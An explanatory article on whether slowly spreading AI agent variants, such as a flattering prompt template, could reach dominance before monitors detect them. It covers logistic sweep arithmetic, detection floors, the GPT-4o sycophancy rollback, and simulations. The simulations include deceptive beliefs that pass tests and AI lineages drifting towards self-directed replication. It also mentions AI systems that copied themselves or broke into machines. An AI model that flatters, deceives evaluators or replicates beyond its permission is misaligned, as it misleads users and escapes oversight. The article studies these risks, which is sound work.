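# Late detection of slow selective sweeps in AI agent populations

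## Agents, variants and the argument about late detection

In a selective sweep, a rare variant spreads to a majority of a population because its carriers leave more copies than their rivals do. The term comes from population genetics, where the variant is usually a mutation. Some researchers now apply evolutionary reasoning to AI agents, which people copy, modify and discard in large numbers. One worry is that a variant with only a small advantage may stay too rare to notice for most of its rise, which could leave little time to act once anyone notices it.

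### Agents and populations of agents

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the consequences, repeating the loop until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget. Current agents reason using a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Developers give the model instructions (the "system prompt"), a memory, and tools such as a web browser.

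Definitions of "agent" vary by field. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set entry conditions for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, instead of choosing a definition. To be included, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps of its own, change things in its environment (talking to a user was not enough), and cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

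Here, a population of agents means all the agents in use that compete for the same users, tasks or computing budget. Many are exact copies, since one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can serve many conversations at once. Some are fine-tuned versions, which a developer has trained a little further. Others have identical weights and differ only in a prompt template or in the notes stored in memory. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so much of the variety among deployed agents probably lies outside the weights.

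Public family trees of AI models already exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descent of models among the 1.86 million on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants across five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that developers change models quickly and in a common direction.

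This is an imperfect picture of an agent population for two reasons. Laufer and colleagues compared licences, language tags and documentation, so their result does not establish whether behavioural traits pass from parent to child. Each model on the platform also counts once, regardless of how many people run it.

### How a trait spreads

Selection needs heredity, variation, and a link between a trait and the number of copies its carriers leave. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a small population with all three. Twenty agents, which ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

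One version of this market charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced and did not penalise wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the experimenters never told the agents the payment rule and gave them no feedback. In 8 of the 10 runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. That happened in none of the 10 control runs, where the experimenters removed agents and chose parents at random.

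So something like a selective sweep can happen among language-model agents under the right rules. But this one happened quickly, among twenty agents under harsh selection, whereas the argument about late detection concerns a variant with a slight advantage in an enormous population.

Suppose a company offers a library of agent templates that users can copy. One template flatters its users a little, and people copy it slightly more often than the others, perhaps without knowing why. Each copy contains the same instructions, so it flatters its users too.

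Nobody has measured a copying rate for such a template, but people's taste for flattery is well documented. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 1,604 participants either read about an interpersonal conflict or discussed one with an AI model. Those who got replies affirming the user's side rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

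The studies measured ratings and one-off choices. A 13% higher score on a seven-point scale does not mean 13% more copies, and a person who enjoys a flattering agent may never share it. The studies make a small advantage plausible but do not measure its size.

The flattering template is a *variant*, a version of an agent's weights, instructions, memory or tools whose distinguishing trait reappears when someone copies the agent or uses it to make successors. The variant's *prevalence*, p, is the share of the agent population that carries it. *Dominance* means a prevalence of 50%.

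The *selection coefficient*, s, measures the size of the variant's advantage. It is the amount by which the variant's log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), grow per unit of time, here per week. The ratio p/(1−p) is the number of carriers for each non-carrier, and it grows by a factor of e^s every week. With s = 0.1 it grows by about 10.5% a week, so if there are 100 flattering agents for every 10,000 others today, there will be roughly 110 for every 10,000 next week.

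In the central equation of the textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics*, a type gains share in proportion to how far its growth rate exceeds the population's average. A template can therefore double its copies in a month and still lose share if the rest of the library triples.

An s of 0.1 per week can be weak or strong selection, depending on how often users replace their agents. If they replace them daily, it is about 0.014 per generation, a slight advantage. If they replace them once a quarter, it is about 1.3 per generation, which is huge by the standards of biology. The term "weak selection" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether s is measured per week or per generation. The pace of change may also be unusual in AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that evolving prompts can change behaviour faster than natural selection changes organisms.

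### Monitors, alarms and response

A *monitor* is any procedure that samples what agents do and checks the sample for trouble, such as a classifier that scores logs, a panel of reviewers, or a running count of user complaints. Every monitor has a *background*, which is what it would record if the variant were absent, including false alarms. Ordinary agents flatter people now and then, so a monitor for flattery never reads zero. The *detection floor* is the lowest prevalence that a given monitor can distinguish from its background.

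The *alarm* is the moment when the monitor's reading crosses the level at which somebody treats it as a real problem. The *lead time* is the time from the alarm to dominance. The *response time*, R, is the time from the alarm until a countermeasure takes effect. If R is longer than the lead time, the alarm comes too late.

One well-documented episode gives values for some of these terms. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that the company released over Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025, and later found to flatter users. Tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked flattery. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend,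 and the alarm came by Sunday, when they could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. R was therefore hours for the partial fix and about two days for the complete one.

The flattering version went from a small trial to general release in two days because one company pushed one update to everyone, so this was not a selective sweep. The change was therefore abrupt enough to notice, and a single decision could reverse it. A template that spreads copy by copy through many companies' libraries would produce no sudden jump, and no single owner could recall it. The episode is still relevant to monitoring, because the trait that gives a variant its advantage may also improve the scores people use to judge it. OpenAI had run several kinds of test, but they did not stop the update, because users'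 approval counted in its favour.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument about late detection runs as follows.

1. Populations of AI agents contain heritable variants with small, lasting advantages.
2. Such a variant spends most of its rise at low prevalence.
3. Monitors cannot tell a variant at low prevalence from the background.
4. The lead time that remains after the alarm is shorter than the response time.

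Therefore people notice the change too late to stop the variant from becoming dominant.

The argument about late detection is an inference from evolutionary theory and the statistics of sampling, not a finding of any single study. Some parts of it are much better supported than others.

The claim about low prevalence follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The prevalence of a variant with a constant advantage follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which stays low for a long time before it rises. The claim therefore depends on the advantage staying constant. If users tire of flattery after six months, for example, the advantage disappears and the sweep stalls.

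Whether agent populations contain such variants is an empirical question, and researchers still dispute whether AI systems evolve by natural selection in the sense Hendrycks (2023) describes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Much may depend on who controls the copying. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. A library of templates that strangers copy from one another looks more like an ecosystem scenario.

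The word "cannot" in premise 3 is too strong as a general statement. A monitor that can count carriers directly, for instance by a lineage identifier in each agent's records, has a far lower detection floor than one that waits for complaints.

The argument looks weakest in its comparison of lead time with response time. A variant with a small s is slow to reach the detection floor, and it is just as slow to get from there to a majority. Most of the rise is over by the time of the alarm, but the remaining third of a very long rise may still take most of a year. The alarm leaves too little time only if the response takes even longer, or if something shortens the lead time, such as an advantage that grows as the variant spreads.

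### The worked example

A numerical example using the flattering template makes these claims easier to test. Suppose the template starts at one agent in a million and has an advantage of s = 0.1 per week, and a monitor checks 10,000 randomly chosen agent runs a week. These figures are hypothetical and don't describe any known template. The example uses 0.1 only because it is a small weekly advantage and easy to calculate with.

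The log-odds start at about −13.8 and reach zero at dominance. They grow by 0.1 a week, so this takes 138 weeks, or roughly two years and eight months.

On average, the monitor's first weekly sample will contain 0.01 carriers, so it will almost certainly contain none. Prevalence doesn't reach one in ten thousand until week 46, when the sample of 10,000 runs should include about one carrier. By then, the rise is a third of the way through its duration. The monitor has checked about 460,000 runs, including about ten carriers mixed in with all the runs in which ordinary agents flattered someone. If ordinary agents flatter in even one run in a hundred, they produce about 100 such runs in each weekly sample, and one more would not stand out.

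### The link to gradual disempowerment

The argument matters most to people who expect humans to lose influence over their institutions slowly, without a single event that forces a reaction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known statement of that fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have needed human labour and thought to run. As AI replaces that labour and thought, they expect both kinds of influence to weaken, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

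Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would simply notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Their main reason differs from the one in the four premises. They think pressures in one system spill into the others, so companies that profit from replacing workers gain the means to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. That explains why people might fail to resist a change even if they see it.

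Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and values as cultural variants that compete and spread. They expect AI to speed up this competition, which would leave societies less time to develop "antibodies" against harmful patterns. They also warn that whole systems can drift from human interests even while each AI system follows the local specification of its goals. A monitor that compared each agent only with its own specification would not detect this drift. They concede that the drift is hard to quantify because many of these whole systems have no external reference point. They call for early-warning indicators but do not work out how common a change must be before a monitor can detect it, or how long a response would take.

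*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that people disagree about how seriously to take the scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two versions of it, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The word "gradual" can also mislead. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes it to mean gradual compared with a sudden takeover, which does not necessarily mean many years. The 138 weeks of the worked example would fit that reading.

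Late detection would make gradual disempowerment harder to stop, but gradual disempowerment does not depend on it. Firms and governments, each following their own incentives, could openly hand over influence to AI agents even if no agent variant outcompeted another.

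## Whether AI agents form populations in which values are selected

The first premise is that populations of AI agents contain heritable variants with small, lasting advantages. A template that spreads because it formats tables neatly does no harm, so the argument is worrying only if some of those variants differ in their values. A value here is a stable tendency in what an agent favours, such as pleasing users over correcting them.

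Most of the debate starts from the three conditions for selection (heredity, variation and unequal copying), which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions don't require DNA. Most of the disagreement about AI is over who does the selecting, which the conditions don't specify.

### The conditions among deployed agents

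Variation is easy to find, and some agents now even alter themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. They propose checking agent systems for five properties:

- the system can create new instances of itself
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass on
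- something rewrites, fine-tunes or merges them
- rewards, benchmarks or market success favour some versions over others
- the agent can reach browsers, cloud servers or similar resources

Many commercial agents have some of these, but Rana and Singh give no count of systems that have all five.

Inheritance depends on what people or programs copy. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying a weights file produces an exact copy, and exact copies cannot evolve. So Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a program that trains their offspring, and errors in writing it act as mutations. A hundred of these models competed for a fixed computing budget. The founding model copied itself exactly about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations the average was 92%, and all 88 models that could still reproduce carried the same two mutations. These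 were selective sweeps, but selection was very strong and favored accurate copying, which is not a value.

Among deployed agents, most heritable variation must therefore come from edits and retraining. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection, and the training of a single model as development, like an organism's growth. On this view, a model passes on a trait in its weights when a developer fine-tunes it or trains a successor on its outputs. Agents can also pass on what they have learned, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls Lamarckian evolution. For example, an agent's notes on which replies were well received could go straight into its successor's memory.

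Showing that an advantage lasts is harder. The variant in the worked example takes 138 weeks to reach a majority, and developers now release new models every few months, so a trait stored in the weights would have to survive many model replacements. The flattering template is more likely to last because users can give the same instructions to the next model, though that model may follow them differently.

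People clearly copy some agents more than others, but it is less clear that values affect which agents they copy. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated token-priced market, accuracy collapsed because it was tied to token use, with a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. Biologists call such traits correlated, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. A value could spread in the same way if it were correlated with something people pay for.

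The control runs are a reason for caution, because average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even without selection. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the rewriting step itself tended to produce more elaborate prompts. A trait can become common because the copying process keeps introducing it, even if its carriers have no advantage.

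### Competition, domestication and escape

Hendrycks thinks Lewontin's conditions are enough to cause trouble. Companies and governments compete, so they adopt the most effective agents and hand over more and more decisions to them. Hendrycks expects the most effective agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. In nature, altruism evolves mainly among kin or through reciprocity, and Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people from far more capable systems. If this is right, agents that lean slightly towards selfishness have a small advantage almost everywhere for as long as the competition lasts.

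Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make AI selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and AI fits this definition because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Market competition does not have to erode safety either. Aircraft and nuclear reactors became safer under competition because customers and regulators punished accidents.

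Boudry and Friederich do not use "domesticated" to mean "safe", and they note that people have also bred dogs to fight. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger.

The comparison with aviation is less reassuring for slow sweeps than for sudden failures. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually establish the cause. A template that leaves a million people slightly too sure of themselves produces no comparable event to investigate.

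Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who drew the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, object that AI is a poor match for livestock. Animal breeders have selected for traits that leave the animals as easy to control as before. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In passages quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the three also question whether anyone controls the breeding. Anyone can easily copy and modify an agent template or a model with public weights. A company may select for docility, and a downstream platform may then select for engagement. Imperfect controls make matters worse by favouring whatever evades them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

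Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds. Varied preferences should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one dangerous type. Boudry adds that chess programs have grown far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control, and that developers retrain a model when it seems to deceive people.

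A shorter version of this case appeared as a letter in PNAS, which had published the original paper. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of complex AI systems can judge only outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that breeders have always judged by outward traits, since for millennia they knew nothing of genes.

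Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how close AI has come to evolving outside human control. That disagreement matters a great deal for Hendrycks's scenario but much less for the flattering template, which spreads because people choose to copy it.

### Breeding for a trait without noticing it

Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for selection by people who are not trying to change a breed. Boudry and Friederich describe it as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and the blind selection of nature. Boudry's defence of decentralised breeding also relies on it, since many of those farmers and dog owners had no plan. Breeders can therefore select for a trait without noticing. They can also get traits they never wanted, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant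 gene.

Boudry says that market pressure has made AI systems sycophantic, which is the trait in the worked example. On the domestication view, a flattering template could spread through ordinary breeding even if nobody wants a more flattering population, because each user picks the agent that is more pleasant to work with.

Foresight has more effect on how long the advantage lasts. Once breeders recognise a trait as harmful, they can select against it, which makes s negative. Boudry and Friederich use this point against predictions that AI systems will gradually evolve to deceive people. Such systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

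The argument about late detection can be read as an attempt to supply that reason, namely that designers do not respond because they cannot tell the change from the background. But the argument works only if designers rely on samples of the whole population. The company that owns the template library could instead test every new template for flattery before listing it. This would test the variant directly, so it would not matter if only one agent in a million carried it. The company would still have to think of testing for flattery, which OpenAI did not do before its GPT-4o update, and the effect in a single template would have to be large enough to measure. Otherwise, the trait could still spread even if the designers were careful.

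### A simulation of selection by testing

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled populations in which test results determine which models leave descendants, and found that better testing can have drawbacks. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs" rather than a language model. Each belief has two numbers: an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value, which is how much good it does. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

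The correlation between the two numbers, ρ, stands for the quality of the test. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

That is 25% when the test carries no information about true value (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ = 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. A model's fitness is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Fitter models leave more copies, and a parameter β sets how many more.

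In the simplest version, which had no mutation, 34.7% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive when the test was uninformative. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19.0% and 21.4% across all settings of β, the strength of selection, but weak selection took longer to get there. Eicher attributes most of the change in these runs to chance and starting conditions, so the runs are weak evidence about a variant with a steady advantage.

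A later version improved the evaluators over the generations by raising ρ. Compared with the baseline, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points and fitness fell by 0.101. True value rose by 0.048, but this increase was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

Fitness in this model is only a test score, so a lower score may mean that a stricter test gave beliefs less undeserved credit. Eicher still considers the loss economically destructive. If a developer improves its tests, its models will look worse, and customers may prefer models from rivals that kept their old tests. Noticing a harmful variant is then not enough, because those who notice it are worse off if they act.

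Eicher got better results by combining improved detection, mutation, and test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and true value rose by 0.122. Eicher's conclusion lists fitness among the improvements, but it changed by −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mutation alone had raised fitness by 0.150, so in the combination it may only have offset a loss caused by the other two measures. Testing the measures in pairs could have settled this, but Eicher did not do so.

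### Sweeps that stop short

A variant with a lasting advantage does not always take over. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copy one another's choice of AI assistant. Each user has one of three models and gives it one of two attitudes, "collective" or "selfish", which makes six types. The models wrote their strategies in advance as short programs for three games. In the public goods game, players can pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In the collective risk game, enough of them must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common pool game, they harvest a shared resource that can run out.

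In each generation the users play in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then picks a random peer and copies that peer's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and payoffs range from 0 to 1. The chance of copying is 50% when payoffs are equal and 73% when the peer's lead is as large as possible. A steady payoff advantage of 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.05 per generation, so selection is fairly weak. In each generation, a user's model also has a 0.25% chance of switching at random, and so does their attitude.

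After 2,000 generations, no type had taken over completely, and the population fluctuated around a typical mixture. The table, from Willis and colleagues' results, gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is scaled from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Group size | Most common type | All selfish users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
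| Public goods | 4 | Gemini, selfish: 27% | 60% | 65% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT, selfish: 38% | 82% | 57% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini, collective: 43% | 44% | 91% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT, selfish: 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT, selfish: 80% | 91% | 23% |
| Common pool | 64 | Claude, selfish: 38% | 81% | 15% |

A single type averaged more than half the population in only two of the six settings, while the selfish attitude did so in five. In the common pool game with groups of 64, no type exceeded 38%, even though four in five users had told their assistant to be selfish. Whether a sweep has reached dominance can therefore depend on which trait people count.

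Willis and colleagues think that small groups help the collective attitude because some of them contain only cooperative players by chance. If those groups do much better than the rest, other users copy them. This advantage depends on which other variants are in the group, so it can shrink or reverse as the mixture changes.

Random switching also limits a sweep, and the worked example shows by how much. Suppose that a fraction u of the flattering agents lose the trait each week, because users delete the flattering instructions. The log-odds then grow by s − u/(1−p) per week instead of s, and growth stops when

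p = 1 − u/s.

With s = 0.1 and a loss of 2% a week, the template levels off at 80%. With a loss of 6% it levels off at 40%, and at 10% or more it cannot spread. A template with s = 0.5 would reach 88% despite a 6% loss. A small advantage therefore makes a variant slow to spread and hard to notice, but also easier to stop, even by users who are just tidying up their prompts.

Differences in taste can have the same effect. If 40% of agents belong to libraries whose users like flattery, the rest belong to libraries whose users dislike it, and nobody copies between the two groups, the template takes over the first group, disappears from the second, and stops at 40% overall. This is a numerical version of Boudry's point about many breeders. Such differences don't help much if nearly everyone likes flattery, and the experiments on flattery suggest that many people do.

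A variant that stops at 40% never becomes dominant, so the question of whether people react before dominance does not apply to it. It could still do a lot of harm at that level.

### The missing field evidence

No published study appears to have tracked a variant carrying a particular value from rarity to dominance among deployed agents. The closest evidence comes from laboratories. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token-priced market, the most successful founding lineage made up 93% of the final agents on average, compared with 32% in the control runs, but each population had only twenty agents. Hintze followed two mutations through a population of a hundred. Willis and colleagues had more agents, but they simulated the users and left out brand loyalty and switching costs.

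The first premise is plausible but unconfirmed. Deployed agents vary, people copy some more than others, and a copied prompt can carry a value with it. But nobody has measured the selection coefficient s for any such value in a deployed population, or shown that an advantage lasted for years.

To measure whether values are being selected, researchers would need to know which agent each new agent came from and how both behaved. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory, tool libraries and changes to the model. Until such records exist, the lack of documented sweeps is only weak evidence that sweeps are rare.

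## How a variant with a small advantage rises

The second premise is that a variant with a small, lasting advantage spends most of its rise at low prevalence. This follows from a short calculation if the advantage stays constant and the population is well mixed, meaning that a copy of any agent can replace any other.

### The logistic curve

The calculation starts from the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker first stated formally in 1978, according to *Replicator Dynamics*. Suppose the population contains only two types, the flattering template with growth rate r₁ and everything else with growth rate r₂. The average growth rate is p r₁ + (1−p) r₂, so the template's own rate exceeds the average by (1−p)(r₁ − r₂). Its share grows by that excess times p. Writing s for r₁ − r₂ gives

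dp/dt = s p(1−p).

If one agent in a million uses the template and s = 0.1 per week, the template gains about one agent in ten million in its first week. The same advantage adds 2.5 agents per hundred each week when half the population uses the template, which is 250,000 times as many.

Dividing both sides by p(1−p) turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of the log-odds, which biologists also call logit(p). That rate is simply s, so the time from prevalence p₁ to prevalence p₂ is

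T = (1/s) [logit(p₂) − logit(p₁)].

Virologists use the same straight line to compare strains of SARS-CoV-2. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* gives its slope as the new strain's growth rate minus that of the old strains. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* calculates that a strain with s = 0.1 per day takes 44 days to rise from 10% to 90%. By the same calculation, a template with s = 0.1 per week takes 44 weeks.

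Julian Huxley estimated in 1942 that a dominant gene with an advantage of 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 5,000 generations to go from 1% to 50% (quoted in Bell, 2010, *Fluctuating selection*). The formula above, which ignores genetic dominance, gives about 4,600.

### Where the time goes

The table applies the formula to a template that starts at one agent in a million. The middle columns show the week it reaches each prevalence.

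| Prevalence | s = 0.5 per week | s = 0.1 per week | s = 0.01 per week | Share of the time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 46 | 461 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 69 | 691 | 50% |
| 1% | 18 | 92 | 922 | 67% |
| 10% | 23 | 116 | 1,162 | 84% |
| 50% | 28 | 138 | 1,382 | 100% |

In the worked example (s = 0.1), the template takes about 92 weeks to reach 1% and 116 weeks to reach 10%. It then takes another 22 weeks to reach 50%, at week 138.

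The last column is the same for every s. Each time in the table is a difference in log-odds divided by s, so s cancels when one time is divided by another. A template spends 84% of its rise below 10% prevalence whether s is 0.01 or 0.5. Weak selection lengthens the whole rise, but most of the rise happens at low prevalence because of the curve's shape. The second premise therefore holds equally for a variant with a large advantage.

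J. B. S. Haldane found a similar cancellation in 1957 when he calculated the "cost of selection", the number of extra deaths (or missing offspring) that a sweep requires among individuals without the favoured gene. *Substitution load revisited* restates the result as roughly −ln(p₀) deaths per member of a population of constant size, where p₀ is the gene's starting prevalence. If the gene starts at one in a million, the total is about 13.8 times the population size. Stronger selection concentrates these deaths in fewer generations but hardly changes the total.

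The percentages depend on where the rise starts and on what counts as dominance. This table gives the share of the rise time spent below 10%.

| Starting prevalence | Dominance at 50% | Dominance at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 89% | 81% |
| One in a million | 84% | 73% |
| One in a thousand | 68% | 52% |
| 1% | 52% | 35% |

A variant can safely be said to spend most of its rise below 10% only if it starts out very rare. If the template library puts the flattering template on its front page and 1% of agents adopt it in the first week, the template takes another 46 weeks to reach a majority and spends only 24 of them below 10%. A company that pushes an update to all its users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, skips the slow early rise.

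Real populations also depart from the curve when there are very few carriers, because luck then matters more than a small advantage. Chotai, Wei and Messer (2024), in *Signatures of selective sweeps in continuous-space populations*, simulated mutations that each began as a single copy in a population of 10,000. Their simulations confirmed the standard formula for a well-mixed population, which gives a mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per generation about a 9.5% chance of taking over and otherwise has it die out. If templates behave similarly, a template that starts at "one in a million" will probably disappear if that means one agent in a population of a million, but the chance is below one in ten thousand if it means a hundred agents in a population of a hundred million.

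Modellers of drug resistance in malaria can avoid this difficulty. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends simulating the spread of a resistance gene for only 10 to 15 parasite generations, at fairly high prevalence, where chance has little effect, and then extending the straight line to the rest of the rise. This works only if the gene's advantage is the same at every prevalence.

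### Selection among AI lineages

The logistic curve does not include randomness. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model selection among AI lineages whose success varies randomly from one generation to the next. A lineage is a group of AI instances with the same heritable policy, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they assume lasts about three months to a year.

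Each instance in the model either provides a service to humans, which slows its own replication, or uses all its resources to replicate. A lineage's type is its aligned share, the fraction of its instances that provide the service. Occasionally a shared failure, such as a hardware or energy shock, hits every instance at once, and humans are more likely to restore the instances that helped them. A higher aligned share therefore slows a lineage's growth in normal generations but helps it recover after a failure. The type that grows fastest in the long run may have an aligned share of zero, one or something in between, depending on how often failures occur, how much the service slows replication and how accurately humans direct their help.

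Lo and Zhao prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two types grows each generation, on average, by the difference in their growth rates. It therefore follows the same straight line as before, but with noise around it. After k generations, the trend has contributed an amount proportional to k, while the random part is typically proportional to √k, so the noise may hide the trend at first but the trend eventually exceeds it.

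Suppose random events in the worked example shift the template's log-odds by about 0.2 in a typical week, twice its weekly advantage. After four weeks, the trend and the accumulated noise are both about 0.4. After 100 weeks, the trend has added 10, while the noise is only about 2. The template still becomes dominant after 138 weeks on average, but it would not be unusual for this to happen 23 weeks earlier or later.

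They also prove that a favoured type that starts at a fraction z₀ of a rival's size takes, on average, at least ln(1/z₀) divided by its growth advantage to catch up. If z₀ is one in a million, the numerator is again 13.8. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, calls this delay the "seed penalty".

Lo and Zhao simulated the end of human control over AI replication to see how long adjustment might take. They began with 101 equally common types, whose aligned shares ranged from 0 to 1. For 40 AI generations, they penalised self-directed behaviour and rewarded instances that humans chose to support, which made the more aligned types more common. They then removed the penalty and the reward and followed the population through 500 random sequences of failures in each of three settings. No new types could appear, so any change came from selection alone.

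In the long run, selection brings the aligned share to 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38 in the three settings. But over the first human generation (50 AI generations in the model), the mean aligned share was at least 0.87 in all three. The share at the end of that generation may have been lower than the mean. The median time to come within 0.05 of the long-run value ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. The setting that ends at 0.20 is the most worrying, because humans in the model need an aligned share of at least one third to survive.

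Selection in this simulation is slow partly because neighbouring types near the best aligned share grow at almost the same rate, so it takes a long time to separate a type at 0.25 from one at 0.20. The slowness does not come from the winner starting at one in a million, since all the types were equally common before the 40 generations of control.

The same model can also produce much faster change. If humans restore helpful and unhelpful instances equally often and give no rewards, and the service uses 5% of an instance's resources, the ratio of the fully aligned type to the fully self-directed type falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 AI generations. Here s is about 0.05 per AI generation, and a self-directed type that began a million times rarer would become as common as the aligned type in about 270 generations. Lo and Zhao chose their parameters for illustration and present their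 thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The length of an AI generation in years depends on how quickly developers replace their models.

### Advantages that change

Biologists can treat s as constant when the two types do not affect each other's growth, as *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* explains. Agents that trade, compete or learn from one another do not meet this condition, and changes in users' tastes can also change s.

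An advantage may fade because rivals improve. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao consider a poorly adapted lineage that in every generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the best behaviour and passes on what it has learned. The better lineage's advantage shrinks as the gap narrows, and when the gap is already small, halving it cuts the advantage to about a quarter.

The template in the worked example would stay rare even if it lost its advantage slowly. If the advantage starts at 0.1 per week and halves every year, the template's log-odds rise by only 7.5 in total, and its share levels off at about 0.2% of agents. The advantage would have to take at least 96 weeks to halve for the template to reach a majority.

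This is only partly reassuring. If the advantage fades because other developers add flattery to their own templates, flattery becomes common even though the original template stays rare. Lo and Zhao show that inherited learning removes the seed penalty, since a population that can learn the favoured behaviour does not have to wait for a rare lineage to replace everyone else. A behaviour that spreads this way could rise from low prevalence much sooner than the logistic curve predicts.

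Tastes and conditions can also reverse. Bell argues that selection in nature is often strong and often changes direction, and that biologists wrongly assumed for a century that it was nearly always weak and steady. A variant whose advantage averages zero over several years has no upward trend, even if it grows quickly in some of those years.

A variant's advantage can also depend on how common it is. *Replicator Dynamics* gives the example of aggressive animals ("hawks") among animals that share food ("doves"). A rare hawk does well because it nearly always meets doves. As hawks become common, they meet each other more often and get nothing when they do, and the population settles at half hawks and half doves.

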